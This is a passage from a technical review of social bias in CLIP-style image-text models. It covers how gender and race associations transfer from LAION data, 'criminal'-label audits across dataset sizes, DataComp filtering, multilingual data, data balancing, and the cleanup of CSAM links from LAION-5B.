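The gender labels could also make the fit look better than it is, because the classifier that produced them is a CLIP-style model. In the check by human annotators, the classifier sometimes inferred a person's gender from clothing when most of the body was hidden. If it took a nurse's uniform as a sign of a woman, and the tested CLIP model had learned the same link, the measured female share of "nurse" and its association score would both be too high, and the two errors would look like transfer from data to model.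 The effect is probably small, since the annotators never disagreed with the classifier about whether someone was male or female, only about whether the image was clear or showed both genders.

Girrbach and colleagues repeated the analysis for 59 crime words and 42 personality traits, and found a much weaker relation between a word's bias in the data and its bias in CLIP within each group. They point to the small number of words as a reason. Another likely reason is that nearly all the crime words were associated with men, both in the data and in CLIP, which leaves little variation to explain.

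The results for race and ethnicity were inconclusive because too few captions combined the words with images of people who are not White. They therefore don't show whether the links measured in the dataset between crime words and Black or Middle Eastern people transfer to models.

### Where the remaining variation could come from

Some of the unexplained variation probably comes from the measurement. Changing only the probe images lowered the unexplained share for the same CLIP model from 43% to 29%.

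Gender bias could also come from indirect associations, which counting the words that appear with men and women would miss. If "mechanic" rarely appears in captions of images that show people but often in captions of images that show engines, and engines appear with men elsewhere, CLIP could link mechanics with men through engines. Girrbach and colleagues leave such second-order effects to later work. *What does CLIP know about a red circle?* (2023) gives an example unrelated to gender. When the researchers drew a red circle around a person in a photograph, CLIP gave higher scores to "missing person" and "suspected murderer". They suspect that the training data contain police images and missing-person notices with people marked this way, but they cannot check because OpenAI's data are private.

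The relation might also be curved, since CLIP's bias seems to grow faster than the line predicts for words that appear almost only with men. But fitting a cubic curve raised $R^2$ by only 1 to 3 percentage points, and more complicated curves added little. Girrbach and colleagues therefore expect modelling indirect associations to help more than fitting a better curve.

The last candidate is amplification, in which a model's bias is stronger than that of its data. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, measured it for 62 occupations in Stable Diffusion. If $T$ is the percentage of women in an occupation's training images and $G$ the percentage in the generated ones, amplification is

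$$A = |G-50| - |T-50|$$

For engineers, women made up 25% of the training images and 10% of the generated ones, so the amplification $A$ is 40 − 25, or 15 points. But many training captions state the person's gender, while the prompts ("A photo of the face of an engineer") do not. Writers tend to mention gender when it is unexpected. For example, captions mentioned it for 68% of female mechanics and 30% of male ones. Among engineers whose captions did not mention gender, only 10% were women, the same as in the generated images, so the amplification disappears.

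Seshadri and colleagues repeated the calculation with training captions that were increasingly similar to the prompts. The table shows the average over all occupations and four prompts, except in the last row, where the captions replace the prompts.

| Training captions used for comparison | Amplification (points) |
|---|---|
| Random captions that name the occupation | 12.57 |
| Those without gender words | 8.66 |
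| Captions closest in wording to the prompts | 6.76 |
| Closest captions, without gender words | 4.35 |
| Random captions, also used as the prompts | 0.68 |

The last figure makes the model look better than it is, because a prompt with "female mechanic" specifies the gender. For captions without gender words, the figure was 2.05 points. Seshadri and colleagues also excluded occupations that leaned towards one gender in the data and the other in the generated images, which removes some of the largest changes. Most of the apparent amplification still seems to come from comparing two different kinds of text. Girrbach and colleagues' figures for the share of women have the same problem, because they include captions that state a gender.

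A general shift towards men could easily be mistaken for amplification. Girrbach and colleagues noticed that CLIP tends to associate words with men when the words appear with about equal numbers of men and women in the data, and that Stable Diffusion draws mostly men for many words that appear mainly with women. *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2025) compared generated images with the US workforce in 365 occupations and found a similar pattern. Stable Diffusion models almost always exaggerated the majority in occupations with more men, but more often reduced it in those with more women. Flux, a newer family of image generators, more often exaggerated both, so a shift towards men cannot explain every model's bias. Part of the shift in Stable Diffusion may come from OpenAI's CLIP text encoder, which was trained on private data that counts of LAION's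 images cannot cover.

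## Social bias after training on a larger dataset

The open-source project OpenCLIP has released models with the same architecture trained on LAION-400M and on LAION-2B. Comparing them is the closest thing to an experiment on how a larger dataset changes a model, which counting who appears in a dataset cannot show. Audits of these models test the common hope that more data will reduce social bias. The results depend on the model, the labels and whether the audit measures how often a model assigns a harmful label or how unevenly it assigns that label across groups.

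### "Criminal" labels on 597 faces

In *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling*, Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues (2024) tested 14 OpenCLIP models on the Chicago Face Database, which has photographs of 597 people with neutral expressions and identical grey T-shirts. The people photographed chose their own race and gender from a short list. The models matched each face to one of eight labels. Seven were the crime-related and non-human labels from OpenAI's 2021 audit, and the researchers added "human being". The table shows the percentage of faces labelled "criminal" by models trained on LAION-400M and by models trained on LAION-2B.

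| Group | ViT-B/32 | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black men | 99.5 → 79.6 | 89.0 → 49.5 | 12.4 → 77.4 |
| Latino men | 98.1 → 51.0 | 84.1 → 38.5 | 1.9 → 71.2 |
| White men | 89.2 → 33.3 | 62.6 → 26.9 | 8.1 → 61.3 |
| Asian men | 88.9 → 9.6 | 41.8 → 9.6 | 0.0 → 28.8 |
| Black women | 81.5 → 8.2 | 43.8 → 32.7 | 21.2 → 41.3 |
| Latina women | 16.1 → 0.9 | 20.5 → 14.3 | 3.6 → 39.3 |
| White women | 9.4 → 0.6 | 12.8 → 21.1 | 2.2 → 23.3 |
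| Asian women | 10.5 → 0.0 | 7.5 → 1.8 | 0.0 → 7.0 |

With the large ViT-L/14 encoder, more data raised the rate in every group, by 65 percentage points for Black men and 69 for Latino men. With the two smaller encoders, more data lowered the rate in every group, except for White women with ViT-B/16. The Mozilla Foundation's *Scaling Generative AI Datasets Disproportionately Scales Racist Outputs* (2024), the study's press release, opens with the ViT-L/14 result as if it were a general rule.

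The disparity sometimes grew even when the rate fell. With ViT-B/32, the rate fell by 20 points for Black men but by 56 for White men, so the gap between them grew from 10 points to 46. The same gap grew from 4 points to 16 with ViT-L/14 and narrowed slightly with ViT-B/16.

The 14 models provide far fewer independent tests, because several are the same model saved after 31 and 32 passes through the data, which leaves at most nine training runs. Only three architectures were available with both datasets, and only one of those is large, so the finding about large models comes from a single pair of models. Nobody has repeated those two runs with other random seeds, so it is unclear how much of the 65-point difference is chance. The LAION-2B model also trained for longer, processing about 32 billion image-text pairs, counting repeats, compared with about 13 billion for the LAION-400M model.

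Model size may not explain the differences between the columns either. ViT-B/32 and ViT-B/16 both have about 150 million parameters, yet after training on LAION-400M they labelled 81.5% and 43.8% of Black women "criminal". They differ mainly in patch size, and ViT-L/14 uses the smallest patches of the three.

### "Criminal" in place of "suspicious person"

Birhane and colleagues also report how the other labels changed. These are the changes for ViT-L/14, in percentage points, when LAION-2B replaced LAION-400M. (Some differ slightly from the first table, apparently because that table averages two saved versions of the LAION-400M model.)

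| Group | "Criminal" | "Suspicious person" | "Human being" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black men | +63 | −65 | +1 |
| Latino men | +69 | −75 | +6 |
| White men | +54 | −52 | −2 |
| Asian men | +29 | −79 | +50 |
| Black women | +20 | −5 | −15 |
| Latina women | +36 | +5 | −41 |
| White women | +21 | +34 | −56 |
| Asian women | +7 | −18 | +11 |

For Black, Latino and White men, "criminal" mostly replaced "suspicious person", and the share given either label hardly changed. The combined share rose most for White women. The switch still matters because "criminal" is a more serious accusation, but the conclusion that more data harmed Black and Latino men most depends on counting two similar labels separately. With both smaller encoders, "human being" became more common in all eight groups.

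The study's abstract also says that more data made the models less likely to assign a non-human label. The rate of such labels was already close to zero, and for these three architectures the reported changes amount to about three faces.

The wording of the label "human being" probably contributes to the high rates of crime-related labels. *On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps* (2023), an earlier version of this work, reports that ViT-L/14 chose it for only 19% of faces after training on LAION-400M and 9% after training on LAION-2B. OpenAI's ViT-L/14 chose it for 13%. Web captions rarely call someone in a portrait a human being, so the phrase may fit these pictures poorly. In OpenAI's 2021 audit, adding the class "child" halved the rate of harmful labels for teenagers. Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that a synonym for "human being", or a different prompt, could reverse their results,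 but argue that the standard choices still produced a serious harm. Their results are a fair warning to anyone who would use such a model on faces, but weaker evidence about the general effect of data size.

### Separating model size, data size and data source

Al Sahili, Patras and Purver (2025), in *Data Matters Most*, compared six models: OpenAI's ViT-B/32 and ViT-L/14, and the same two architectures trained on each of LAION-400M and LAION-2B. They tested the models on 10,954 FairFace portraits and on PATA, a set of 4,934 pictures of people in 24 kinds of scene, such as offices and laboratories. Including PATA partly addresses the concern that posed faces differ from the pictures a model is used on in practice.

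They tested three kinds of label. The first consists of crime-related and non-human terms. The others are adjectives for "communion" (roughly, warmth towards others) and "agency" (roughly, assertiveness and competence), in captions of the form "photo of a … person". If a model gives a label to a share $p_A$ of one group and $p_B$ of another, their measure of disparity, called max skew, comes to

$$S_{A,B}=\frac{\max(p_A,p_B)}{\min(p_A,p_B)}-1$$

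If a model labels 12% of Black men and 8% of White men "criminal", the skew is 0.5, because the first rate is 50% higher. For race, the researchers average the skew over all pairs of groups. The table shows the skew for crime-related labels.

| Encoder and training data | Gender, FairFace | Gender, PATA | Race, FairFace | Race, PATA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32, OpenAI | 1.19 | 1.09 | 1.81 | 3.59 |
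| ViT-B/32, LAION-400M | 0.45 | 1.86 | 1.64 | 0.69 |
| ViT-B/32, LAION-2B | 1.07 | 1.98 | 1.30 | 1.34 |
| ViT-L/14, OpenAI | 0.23 | 0.20 | 5.28 | 1.54 |
| ViT-L/14, LAION-400M | 2.18 | 3.10 | 2.76 | 2.18 |
| ViT-L/14, LAION-2B | 2.65 | 1.24 | 4.02 | 4.64 |

In the study by Al Sahili and colleagues, skew rose in 14 of the 24 comparisons between LAION-400M and LAION-2B and fell in the other 10. The comparisons cover two encoders, two image sets, three kinds of label and two attributes. Al Sahili and colleagues nevertheless write that every measure of bias worsened when LAION grew, and Girrbach and colleagues cite the study as showing that the larger dataset increased bias. The clearest increase is in racial skew for crime-related labels with ViT-L/14, which rose on both image sets. This agrees with the widening gap between Black and White men in the Chicago photographs.

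Model size had a more consistent effect among the LAION models. Moving from ViT-B/32 to ViT-L/14 raised skew in 18 of 24 comparisons, lowered it in four and left two unchanged. The same change in OpenAI's models raised six measures and lowered six, with a large fall in gender skew for crime-related labels. The effect of a larger encoder on bias may therefore depend on the training data, although chance could also explain some of the difference because there was only one model for each combination of encoder size and dataset.

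The paper contradicts itself about how the data source affects bias. Its abstract says that replacing OpenAI's data with LAION improves gender fairness and increases racial skew, while its results section says that LAION models are more gender-biased. The figures support the results section on gender, since the LAION-400M model has the higher skew in 8 of 12 comparisons with an OpenAI model of the same size. Neither source has clearly higher racial skew, with OpenAI's models higher in 6 comparisons, LAION's in 5, and 1 tie.

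Max skew can also be large when a label is rare. If a model labels 0.5% of one group and 2.5% of another as criminal, the skew is 4, although the rates differ by only two percentage points. ViT-L/14 trained on either LAION dataset gave crime-related labels to 3% of FairFace portraits, so its high skews may depend on small numbers of faces.

The frequency of harmful labels followed yet another pattern. When LAION grew, the rate of crime-related labels stayed the same or fell by one point, whereas Birhane and colleagues found a sharp increase with ViT-L/14. On FairFace, negative communion adjectives became more common with ViT-B/32 (from 16% of portraits to 42%) and slightly less common with ViT-L/14 (from 20% to 17%). In the Chicago test, by contrast, the small encoders improved and the large one got worse.

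### Hateful captions and other differences between the datasets

LAION-2B could affect bias through its content as well as its size. *Into the LAION's Den* (Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues, 2023) compared a sample of 3.2 million captions from LAION-400M with one of 12.8 million from LAION-2B. It used pysentimiento, an open-source program with a hate-speech model trained to detect misogyny and racism. For each caption, the model estimates the probability that the text is hateful, that it targets particular people and that it is aggressive. The researchers flagged a caption if any of the three probabilities exceeded 50%.

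They flagged 0.298% of the LAION-400M captions and 0.344% of the LAION-2B captions, and the samples are large enough that the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The second rate is 15% higher than the first. The paper reports a more cautious relative increase of nearly 12%, which compares the top of the LAION-400M confidence interval with the bottom of the LAION-2B interval. Extrapolated to the full datasets, the rates imply about 1.2 million flagged captions in LAION-400M and 8 million in LAION-2B, a gap mostly due to LAION-2B's larger size.

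The program's errors make the absolute rates uncertain. It gave a political headline about government spending on illegal immigrants a 90% probability of being hateful, and it flagged the slogan on a personalised T-shirt as targeted. Such errors would cancel out of the comparison only if both datasets had the same mix of headlines, slogans and other text. Birhane and colleagues suggest that the increase came from LAION-2B's looser CLIP filter and a greater reliance on low-quality parts of Common Crawl, but they did not test either explanation.

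They also did not test whether the extra hateful captions change a model's behaviour. An increase of about 5 captions in 10,000 seems too small to account for the ViT-L/14 result, and it cannot by itself explain why the smaller encoders chose "criminal" less often after training on the same data.

The datasets may also differ in whom they show. Al Sahili and colleagues assume that LAION-2B has the same demographic profile as LAION-400M, but the available counts are too rough to check this. Of the people in LAION-400M whom Girrbach and colleagues labelled as men or women, about 55% were men. *Unmasking LAION-5B* (2026) ran two face classifiers on the English LAION-2B and its multilingual counterpart. One estimated that 57 to 61% of the people were male, the other more than 70%. The gap between the two classifiers is larger than the gap between the first one's estimate and the LAION-400M figure,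 so a real change in the share of men could easily go unnoticed.

### Comparisons across many models

Studying more models makes the findings depend less on any single training run. Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance*, examined 131 CLIP models trained on 26 datasets, including newer ones such as DFN, DataComp and Google's WebLI. They measured whether a model's vectors for one group, such as European Americans, are closer to those for pleasant words or pictures than its vectors for another group, such as African Americans. They then fitted a regression to predict the size of this association from the model's architecture, parameter count, training data family and dataset size.

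The family of training data had a significant effect on the association score, but the number of parameters and the size of the dataset did not. Compared with models trained on CC12M, the score was higher by 0.33 for LAION, 0.35 for OpenAI's data and 0.61 for the filtered dataset DFN. The study had some chance of separating the effect of size from that of source because 29 of the models had trained on LAION subsets of different sizes. It is the best evidence against a general rule that more data makes bias worse, but the regression estimates an average trend, so it could miss opposite effects in small and large models that cancel out.

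The result for DFN is harder to interpret. Some of the tests measure whether a model treats flowers as more pleasant than insects, or musical instruments as more pleasant than weapons. Scores on these tests rise strongly with a model's general accuracy. DFN models are accurate, so part of their higher score may reflect harmless associations. For gender, a stronger link between women and pleasantness counts as more bias, but this doesn't measure whether a model labels someone a criminal.

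Other findings differ on how dataset size affects bias. Ghate and colleagues cite work by Berg and others on nine CLIP models, in which larger training datasets were associated with less gender bias. Wolfe, Dangol and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Scale and Societal Consistency Mediate Facial Impression Bias in Vision-Language AI*, found that models trained on more data more closely matched the structure of people's biases in judging character from faces. Models that fit web data better may reproduce more of its subtle prejudices, including ones that a short list of crime-related labels would miss.

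There is still little evidence on the newest encoders. *Breaking Language Barriers or Reinforcing Bias?* (Al Sahili, Patras and Purver, 2025) audited four multilingual models in ten languages. One was a version of SigLIP 2 that its developers had tried to debias. The results contradict the idea that training in many languages reduces bias. However, the four models differ in much more than the amount of data, so comparing them cannot show whether a larger dataset would reduce or increase bias in a current encoder.

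## Filtering and balancing the training data

Researchers can isolate the effect of training data by changing only the image–text pairs while keeping the model and the amount of training fixed. Such experiments show that filtering can raise accuracy considerably, but also that a filter that raises the score on one benchmark can make a model worse at recognising homes, belongings and landmarks in places the benchmark covers poorly.

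### DataComp

Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues (2023), in *DataComp*, set up a competition in which entrants select training data from CommonPool, a collection of 12.8 billion image–text pairs from Common Crawl. Before releasing CommonPool, the organisers removed near-copies of test images, dropped about 19% of the downloaded pairs as unsafe, and blurred faces. The organisers' code trains a CLIP model on each entrant's subset and scores it on 38 tests. All models at a given scale process the same number of pairs, so training repeats a small subset more often than a large one.

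Gadre and colleagues tried several simple filters:

- The basic filter keeps English captions above a minimum length and images above a minimum size.
- The text-based filter keeps English captions that contain an ImageNet class name.
- The image-based filter sorts images into 100,000 clusters by their CLIP vectors and keeps the clusters closest to ImageNet's training images.
- The CLIP-score filter works like LAION's but keeps the 30% of pairs with the highest scores.

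These results are for a ViT-B/16 model and a pool of 1.28 billion pairs. The shifted average covers the five usual sets and ImageNet-O.

| Filter | Pairs kept (millions) | ImageNet (%) | Average of shifted sets (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,280 | 45.9 | 37.8 |
| Basic | 298 | 51.6 | 42.3 |
| Text-based | 317 | 56.1 | 46.5 |
| Image-based | 293 | 57.2 | 45.4 |
| CLIP score | 384 | 57.8 | 47.4 |
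| Image-based and CLIP score | 140 | 63.1 | 50.8 |

The best filter discarded almost 90% of the pool and raised ImageNet accuracy by 17 points. Discarding pairs at random never helped, so the gain came from the choice of pairs to keep. With the full 12.8 billion pairs and a ViT-L/14 model, the same filter raised ImageNet accuracy from 72.3% to 79.2% and average accuracy under distribution shift from 61.2% to 67.9%. Accuracy still fell by about 11 points under shift, as it did without filtering.

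The selected 1.4 billion pairs form DataComp-1B. A ViT-L/14 model trained on them scores clearly higher on ImageNet than equally trained models that learned from LAION-2B (73.1%) or OpenAI's data (75.5%). When Gadre and colleagues applied LAION's filter to CommonPool, the resulting model scored 55.3%, against 55.7% for one trained on the same number of LAION-2B pairs, so the raw web data do not explain DataComp-1B's lead over LAION-2B.

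Part of the gain probably comes from making the training data more like the benchmark. The image-based filter selects pictures that resemble ImageNet's, and it beats the text-based filter by 1.1 points on ImageNet but trails it by 1.1 points under distribution shift. ImageNet contains few drawings, so the image-based filter may discard many renditions that help on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch. At the largest scale, LAION's filter had a higher average score than the winning combination for matching images with captions (62.0% against 60.8%).

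ImageNet accuracy can help in choosing a filter because it had a correlation of 0.99 with the average over all the tests, but its correlation with individual tests varied widely and was sometimes negative.

### What a CLIP-score filter discards

*Who's in and who's out?* measures how the CLIP-score filter changes the make-up of CommonPool. The researchers applied the filter to 12.8 million pairs and calculated pass rates, the share of each kind of pair that the filter keeps. The filter was set to keep 30% of pairs overall.

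To study gender, they ran 100,000 images through Amazon Rekognition, a commercial face-analysis service, which detected exactly one face in about 11,000 of them. Images labelled male outnumbered those labelled female by 42.1% before filtering and by 63.9% afterwards, although the two groups' pass rates differed by only 3.8 percentage points. When they instead classified the faces by comparing them with those in the Chicago Face Database, the male surplus grew from 26% to 39%.

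Among people who looked younger than 20, female faces were more common and passed the filter more often, while the reverse was true for older people. The researchers call this exclusion amplification because the filter removes a larger share of groups that are already scarce.

The pattern did not hold for race. The second method labelled about two thirds of the faces White, but images labelled Black passed the filter more often than those labelled White, and images labelled Asian passed least often. These labels are uncertain because they come from the vectors of a CLIP model, the same kind of model that does the filtering.

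Captions with words such as "lesbian", "gay" or "transgender" passed the filter much less often than captions with other identity words. English captions had a pass rate of 48%, which raised their share from 35.5% to about 57%. This is unsurprising, since OpenAI trained CLIP on English text. Websites from Western countries also had higher pass rates, and some of that difference remained among English captions alone.

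Pictures from stock-photo sites passed the filter most often, at a rate 20 points above that of any other category of website. These sites need accurate descriptions to sell their pictures, which suggests that some groups' pictures may pass less often because they appear on sites with poor captions. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot separate this effect from bias in CLIP itself. In either case, a model trained on the filtered data will learn from fewer of those pictures.

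### English captions and the rest of the world

In *No Filter*, Pouget, Beyer and colleagues (2024) tested whether discarding images makes a model worse at recognising similar ones, which counting the discarded images does not show. They trained SigLIP models on three versions of WebLI, Google's private web dataset. The first kept only image-text pairs with English captions, the second kept captions in all languages, and the third used the same images as the second but with the non-English captions machine-translated into English. The researchers trained three models per version with different random seeds, and each model processed 10 billion pairs.

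Four of the tests use pictures from many countries. Dollar Street shows household items from 63 countries and records each household's income. GeoDE has photographs of 40 kinds of object from six world regions. GLDv2 shows landmarks in 84 countries, and MaRVL covers concepts chosen by native speakers of Indonesian, Mandarin, Swahili, Tamil and Turkish. The table also includes ImageNet and COCO, a set of captioned photographs. The pictures in both come mostly from Western countries. All figures are percentages.

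| Test | English only | Worldwide | Worldwide, translated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dollar Street | 48.5 | 48.8 | 50.0 |
| GLDv2 | 43.8 | 46.2 | 49.5 |
| GeoDE | 91.8 | 92.0 | 92.8 |
| MaRVL | 68.3 | 69.1 | 70.0 |
| ImageNet | 70.4 | 66.8 | 68.2 |
| COCO, finding the right caption | 59.3 | 55.8 | 54.0 |

The English-only model scores highest on the two Western tests, ImageNet and COCO, but lowest on all four worldwide tests. A developer who looked only at the Western tests would therefore choose the training data that works worst for the rest of the world. In one example, the English-only model mistakes the Milad Tower in Iran for the CN Tower in Canada.

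Accuracy varied widely with household income. On Dollar Street, the English-only model recognised 29.9% of items in the poorest homes, with monthly incomes up to $200, and 62.4% in the richest, a gap of 32.5 points. Training on worldwide data with translated captions narrowed the gap to 27.4 points, so English-only filtering accounts for a modest part of it. The worldwide data also raised accuracy on Dollar Street images from Africa and South America but lowered it somewhat on those from North America and Europe.

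Translation matters because the class names in these tests are in English. Without it, worldwide data gained only 0.3 points on Dollar Street, which is within the variation between runs. Pouget and colleagues also trained a linear classifier to predict, from the image vectors alone, the country where a photograph was taken. With 25 labelled GeoDE images per country, accuracy was 23.2% for the English-only model, 37.1% for the worldwide model and 36.5% for the worldwide model with translation. The English-only image encoder had evidently learned less about the differences between countries.

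Multilingual tests may not reveal such differences. XM3600 has pictures from 36 language regions, but the three kinds of model did about equally well at matching them with English captions. The researchers found that tourists had probably taken most of the pictures from non-Western countries.

### Global data first, English data last

Pouget and colleagues then tried to improve the worldwide scores without losing accuracy on ImageNet, either by switching datasets during training or by mixing them from the start. The worldwide data in this comparison have translated captions.

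| Training data | GLDv2 (%) | ImageNet (%) |
|---|---|---|
| English only | 43.8 | 70.4 |
| Worldwide, then English for the last sixth | 45.9 | 70.3 |
| Mixture, five parts English to one part worldwide | 46.4 | 70.3 |
| Mixture, equal parts | 48.3 | 69.7 |
| Worldwide only | 49.5 | 68.2 |

Finishing training on English data matches the English-only model on ImageNet and gains about 2 of the 5.6 points that worldwide data can add on landmarks. The equal mixture keeps about four fifths of the 5.6 points but loses 0.7 points on ImageNet. Finishing with English often takes only 50,000 further training steps, while a new mixture requires training a model from scratch, with more than 12 times the compute.

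The researchers conclude that models trained first on English data remain behind on worldwide tests even after further training on worldwide data, but their landmark results fit this conclusion poorly. A model that switched from English to worldwide data for the last third of training scored 49.2% on GLDv2 and 68.4% on ImageNet, almost the same as a model trained on worldwide data throughout. On these two tests, the data used last seem to matter most.

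Training data can be filtered for quality without restricting it to English. Pouget and colleagues also scored image-text pairs with a model trained on global data and discarded about 60% of them. Models trained on worldwide data still did better on Dollar Street, GLDv2 and GeoDE, while English-only models still did better on ImageNet and COCO.

### Does worldwide data still cost English accuracy?

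Chuang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *MetaCLIP 2*, report that a large enough model can use worldwide data without losing accuracy on ImageNet. Like OpenAI's search for CLIP's data, their selection method looks for listed words and phrases in captions and limits how often common entries appear. If $n$ captions match an entry and the limit is $t$, each of them gets a sampling probability of

$$p = \min\left(1,\frac{t}{n}\right)$$

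With the English limit of 170,000, a phrase that matches 1.7 million captions keeps each one with a probability of 0.1, while a phrase that matches 5,000 keeps them all. A caption that also matches a rare phrase has another chance of being selected.

For worldwide data, Chuang and colleagues made a separate list for each language and set each limit so that rare entries supply the same share of matches, about 6%, in every language. The English limit is too high for languages with few captions and would let their common entries crowd out rare ones. A small ViT-B/32 model reached 61.1% accuracy on ImageNet with one limit for all languages, 64.7% with separate limits and 67.5% with English data alone.

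The larger models gave these results.

| Encoder | Data | Pairs processed (billions) | ImageNet (%) | GLDv2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/14 | English | 13 | 79.5 | – |
| ViT-L/14 | Worldwide | 29 | 78.8 | – |
| ViT-H/14 | English | 13 | 80.4 | 52.8 |
| ViT-H/14 | Worldwide | 13 | 79.5 | 65.8 |
| ViT-H/14 | Worldwide | 29 | 81.3 | 69.0 |

With equal training, the ViT-H/14 model still scored 0.9 points lower on ImageNet with worldwide data than with English-only data, though it scored 13 points higher on landmarks. The ImageNet loss disappeared only when the model processed 2.3 times as many pairs, so that it saw as many English pairs as before. The smaller ViT-L/14 model lost accuracy even then. The comparison does not include an English-only model that processed 29 billion pairs, so it is unclear how much of the final ImageNet gain comes from the non-English captions and how much from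 longer training.

The benefit also varied by test. Between the first and last ViT-H/14 models, accuracy rose by 16 points on landmarks and 0.7 points on Dollar Street, but did not change on GeoDE. Captions in local languages may help most with things that have local names.

### Balancing gender and occupation

Filters change who appears in the training data as a side effect. In *CLIP the Bias*, Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues (2024) changed the data's makeup deliberately and retrained CLIP. This tests the link between data and model more directly than the correlations that Girrbach and colleagues found. *CLIP the Bias* distinguishes two kinds of bias. Representation bias is a difference in how often groups appear, such as more men than women. Association bias is a difference in how often a label goes with each group, such as "pilot" going with a larger share of men than of women.

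Their algorithm, M4 (Multi-Modal Moment Matching), gives each training example a weight $q$ between 0 and 1, which determines its chance of staying in the dataset. Let $s$ be 1 if an example belongs to a group and 0 if not, let $\pi$ be the desired share of that group, and let $y$ be 1 if the example has a given label, such as "pilot". The weights should satisfy

$$\bigl|\mathbb{E}[q\,(s-\pi)]\bigr| \le \epsilon_R \qquad\text{and}\qquad \bigl|\mathbb{E}[q\,(s-\pi)\,y]\bigr| \le \epsilon_D$$

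for every group and label, where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the data and the two $\epsilon$ are small tolerances. The left-hand condition gives the group its desired share of the whole dataset, and the right-hand one gives it the same share of the examples with the label.

Suppose a dataset has 100 pictures, each showing one person. Sixty show men, 12 of them pilots, and 40 show women, 2 of them pilots. To get equal numbers of men and women, with the same share of pilots in each group, the algorithm could keep every picture of a woman, 2 of the 12 male pilots and 38 of the 48 other men. The remaining 80 pictures would show 40 men and 40 women, with 2 pilots in each group. Real data have many overlapping labels, and sometimes no set of weights satisfies every condition. M4 therefore penalizes violations instead of forbidding them, and otherwise keeps the weights as even as possible.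 In the experiments, it retained about 90% of the data.

Alabdulmohsin and colleagues trained over 150 models, most of them on a billion pairs from WebLI. To measure representation bias, they had the models choose between "man" and "woman" for 8,000 ImageNet pictures, most of which show no people. An unbiased model should favour neither word on average. Balancing the data reduced the bias, which depended mainly on the data used last in training, even if that data made up only a tenth of the total. Brief fine-tuning on balanced data can therefore correct the bias.

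Association bias changed more slowly. It fell in proportion to the time spent training on balanced data, whether that data came first or last. The researchers therefore recommend using balanced data from the start.

To break indirect links between occupations and gender, the team also balanced related words, such as "computer" and "briefcase". This further reduced representation bias, but association bias was worse than when they balanced occupations alone, probably because the added conditions competed with the original ones.

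Even with balanced data, much of the association bias remained. In one test, a SigLIP model was given random pictures of a man and a woman and chose which one showed a person in a given occupation, such as a nurse. The table gives the difference, in percentage points, between how often it chose each gender for the most biased occupation.

| Pictures | Original data | Balanced data |
|---|---|---|
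| FairFace | 38.8 | 29.9 |
| UTKFace | 38.2 | 33.7 |
| MIAP (everyday scenes) | 28.4 | 20.5 |

On FairFace, a difference of 38.8 points means that the model chose one gender about 69% of the time. Balancing the data lowered this to about 65%, so equalising the labelled associations reduces the bias but is not enough to remove it. Indirect associations and errors in the automatic labels could both explain some of the remaining bias.

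In models trained on lightly filtered data, balancing improved classification on average but made the models worse at matching pictures with captions. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues traced both effects to the loss of images of people, which are rare in ImageNet but make up over 40% of COCO. But in the SigLIP model, which was trained on data filtered for quality, balancing raised ImageNet accuracy from 77.0% to 77.5% and the rate of finding a correct COCO caption among the top five from 86.0% to 87.1%.

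### Correcting a model after training

Correcting a finished model's embeddings, the vectors it produces, takes far less computation than retraining. Projection, for example, removes the part of each vector that lies along a chosen direction, such as the one separating "man" from "woman". Adversarial training adjusts the model until another network can no longer predict gender from its output. But a model that cannot represent gender may fail to distinguish "father" from "mother" in a caption. Balancing the training data avoided this problem, since the retrained models recognised gender about as well as before. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues recommend combining balanced data with corrections during or after training, because balancing alone left too much bias.

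Similar corrections exist for sexual and violent content, but the loss of accuracy is clearer. *Safe-CLIP* (2023) describes fine-tuning that steers unsafe pictures and texts towards safe matches. In six tests with unsafe queries, the original CLIP returned an unsafe item as its top result 41% to 66% of the time, while the corrected model did so 8% to 35% of the time. According to *SafeR-CLIP* (2025), the correction also lowered average zero-shot accuracy on 11 benchmarks by 22%. That paper's newer method improves on the reduced accuracy by 8%, which recovers only part of the loss.

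### The withdrawal of LAION-5B

Some material must be removed from a dataset regardless of the effect on accuracy. In December 2023, Thiel reported in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* that LAION-5B contained links to child sexual abuse material (CSAM). He compared entries with hashes, or digital fingerprints, of known abuse images, and used image classifiers and searches for similar pictures to find new candidates for outside experts to check. According to The Register's *Study uncovers presence of CSAM in popular AI training dataset* (2023), more than 32 million entries were examined and 1,008 images were validated, a total the Stanford team called a significant undercount.

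LAION withdrew its datasets on 19 December 2023 (LAION, 2023). In August 2024 it released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, with 5.5 billion pairs. LAION (2024) explains that child-protection organisations in Britain and Canada supplied over 16 million hashes of suspected material. LAION matched these and Thiel's hashes against its own records, so it could remove 2,236 links without opening them. It also removed links that Human Rights Watch had reported because they could expose children's private information.

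LAION calls 2,236 an upper bound because many of the links are probably dead. But it is an upper bound only for material the organisations already knew about, since hashes cannot identify new images. LAION's count and Stanford's warning of an undercount can therefore both be right.

LAION's classifier had given most of the matched images a probability above 0.99 of being unsafe, so a strict threshold would have caught them earlier. The research version of Re-LAION-5B drops about 65 million pairs that score above 0.95 and have suspicious keywords. A safer version uses a threshold of 0.45 and drops 176 million.

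Stricter filters also discard harmless images. Schuhmann and colleagues report that an early classifier for LAION-5B caught 96.5% of the sexual images in a test but flagged 8.0% of the safe ones. Automatic filters miss explicit material too. *Who's in and who's out?* estimates from a sample of 400,000 CommonPool pairs that at least 6 million pairs with sexually explicit text remained in the full pool after DataComp's safety filter.

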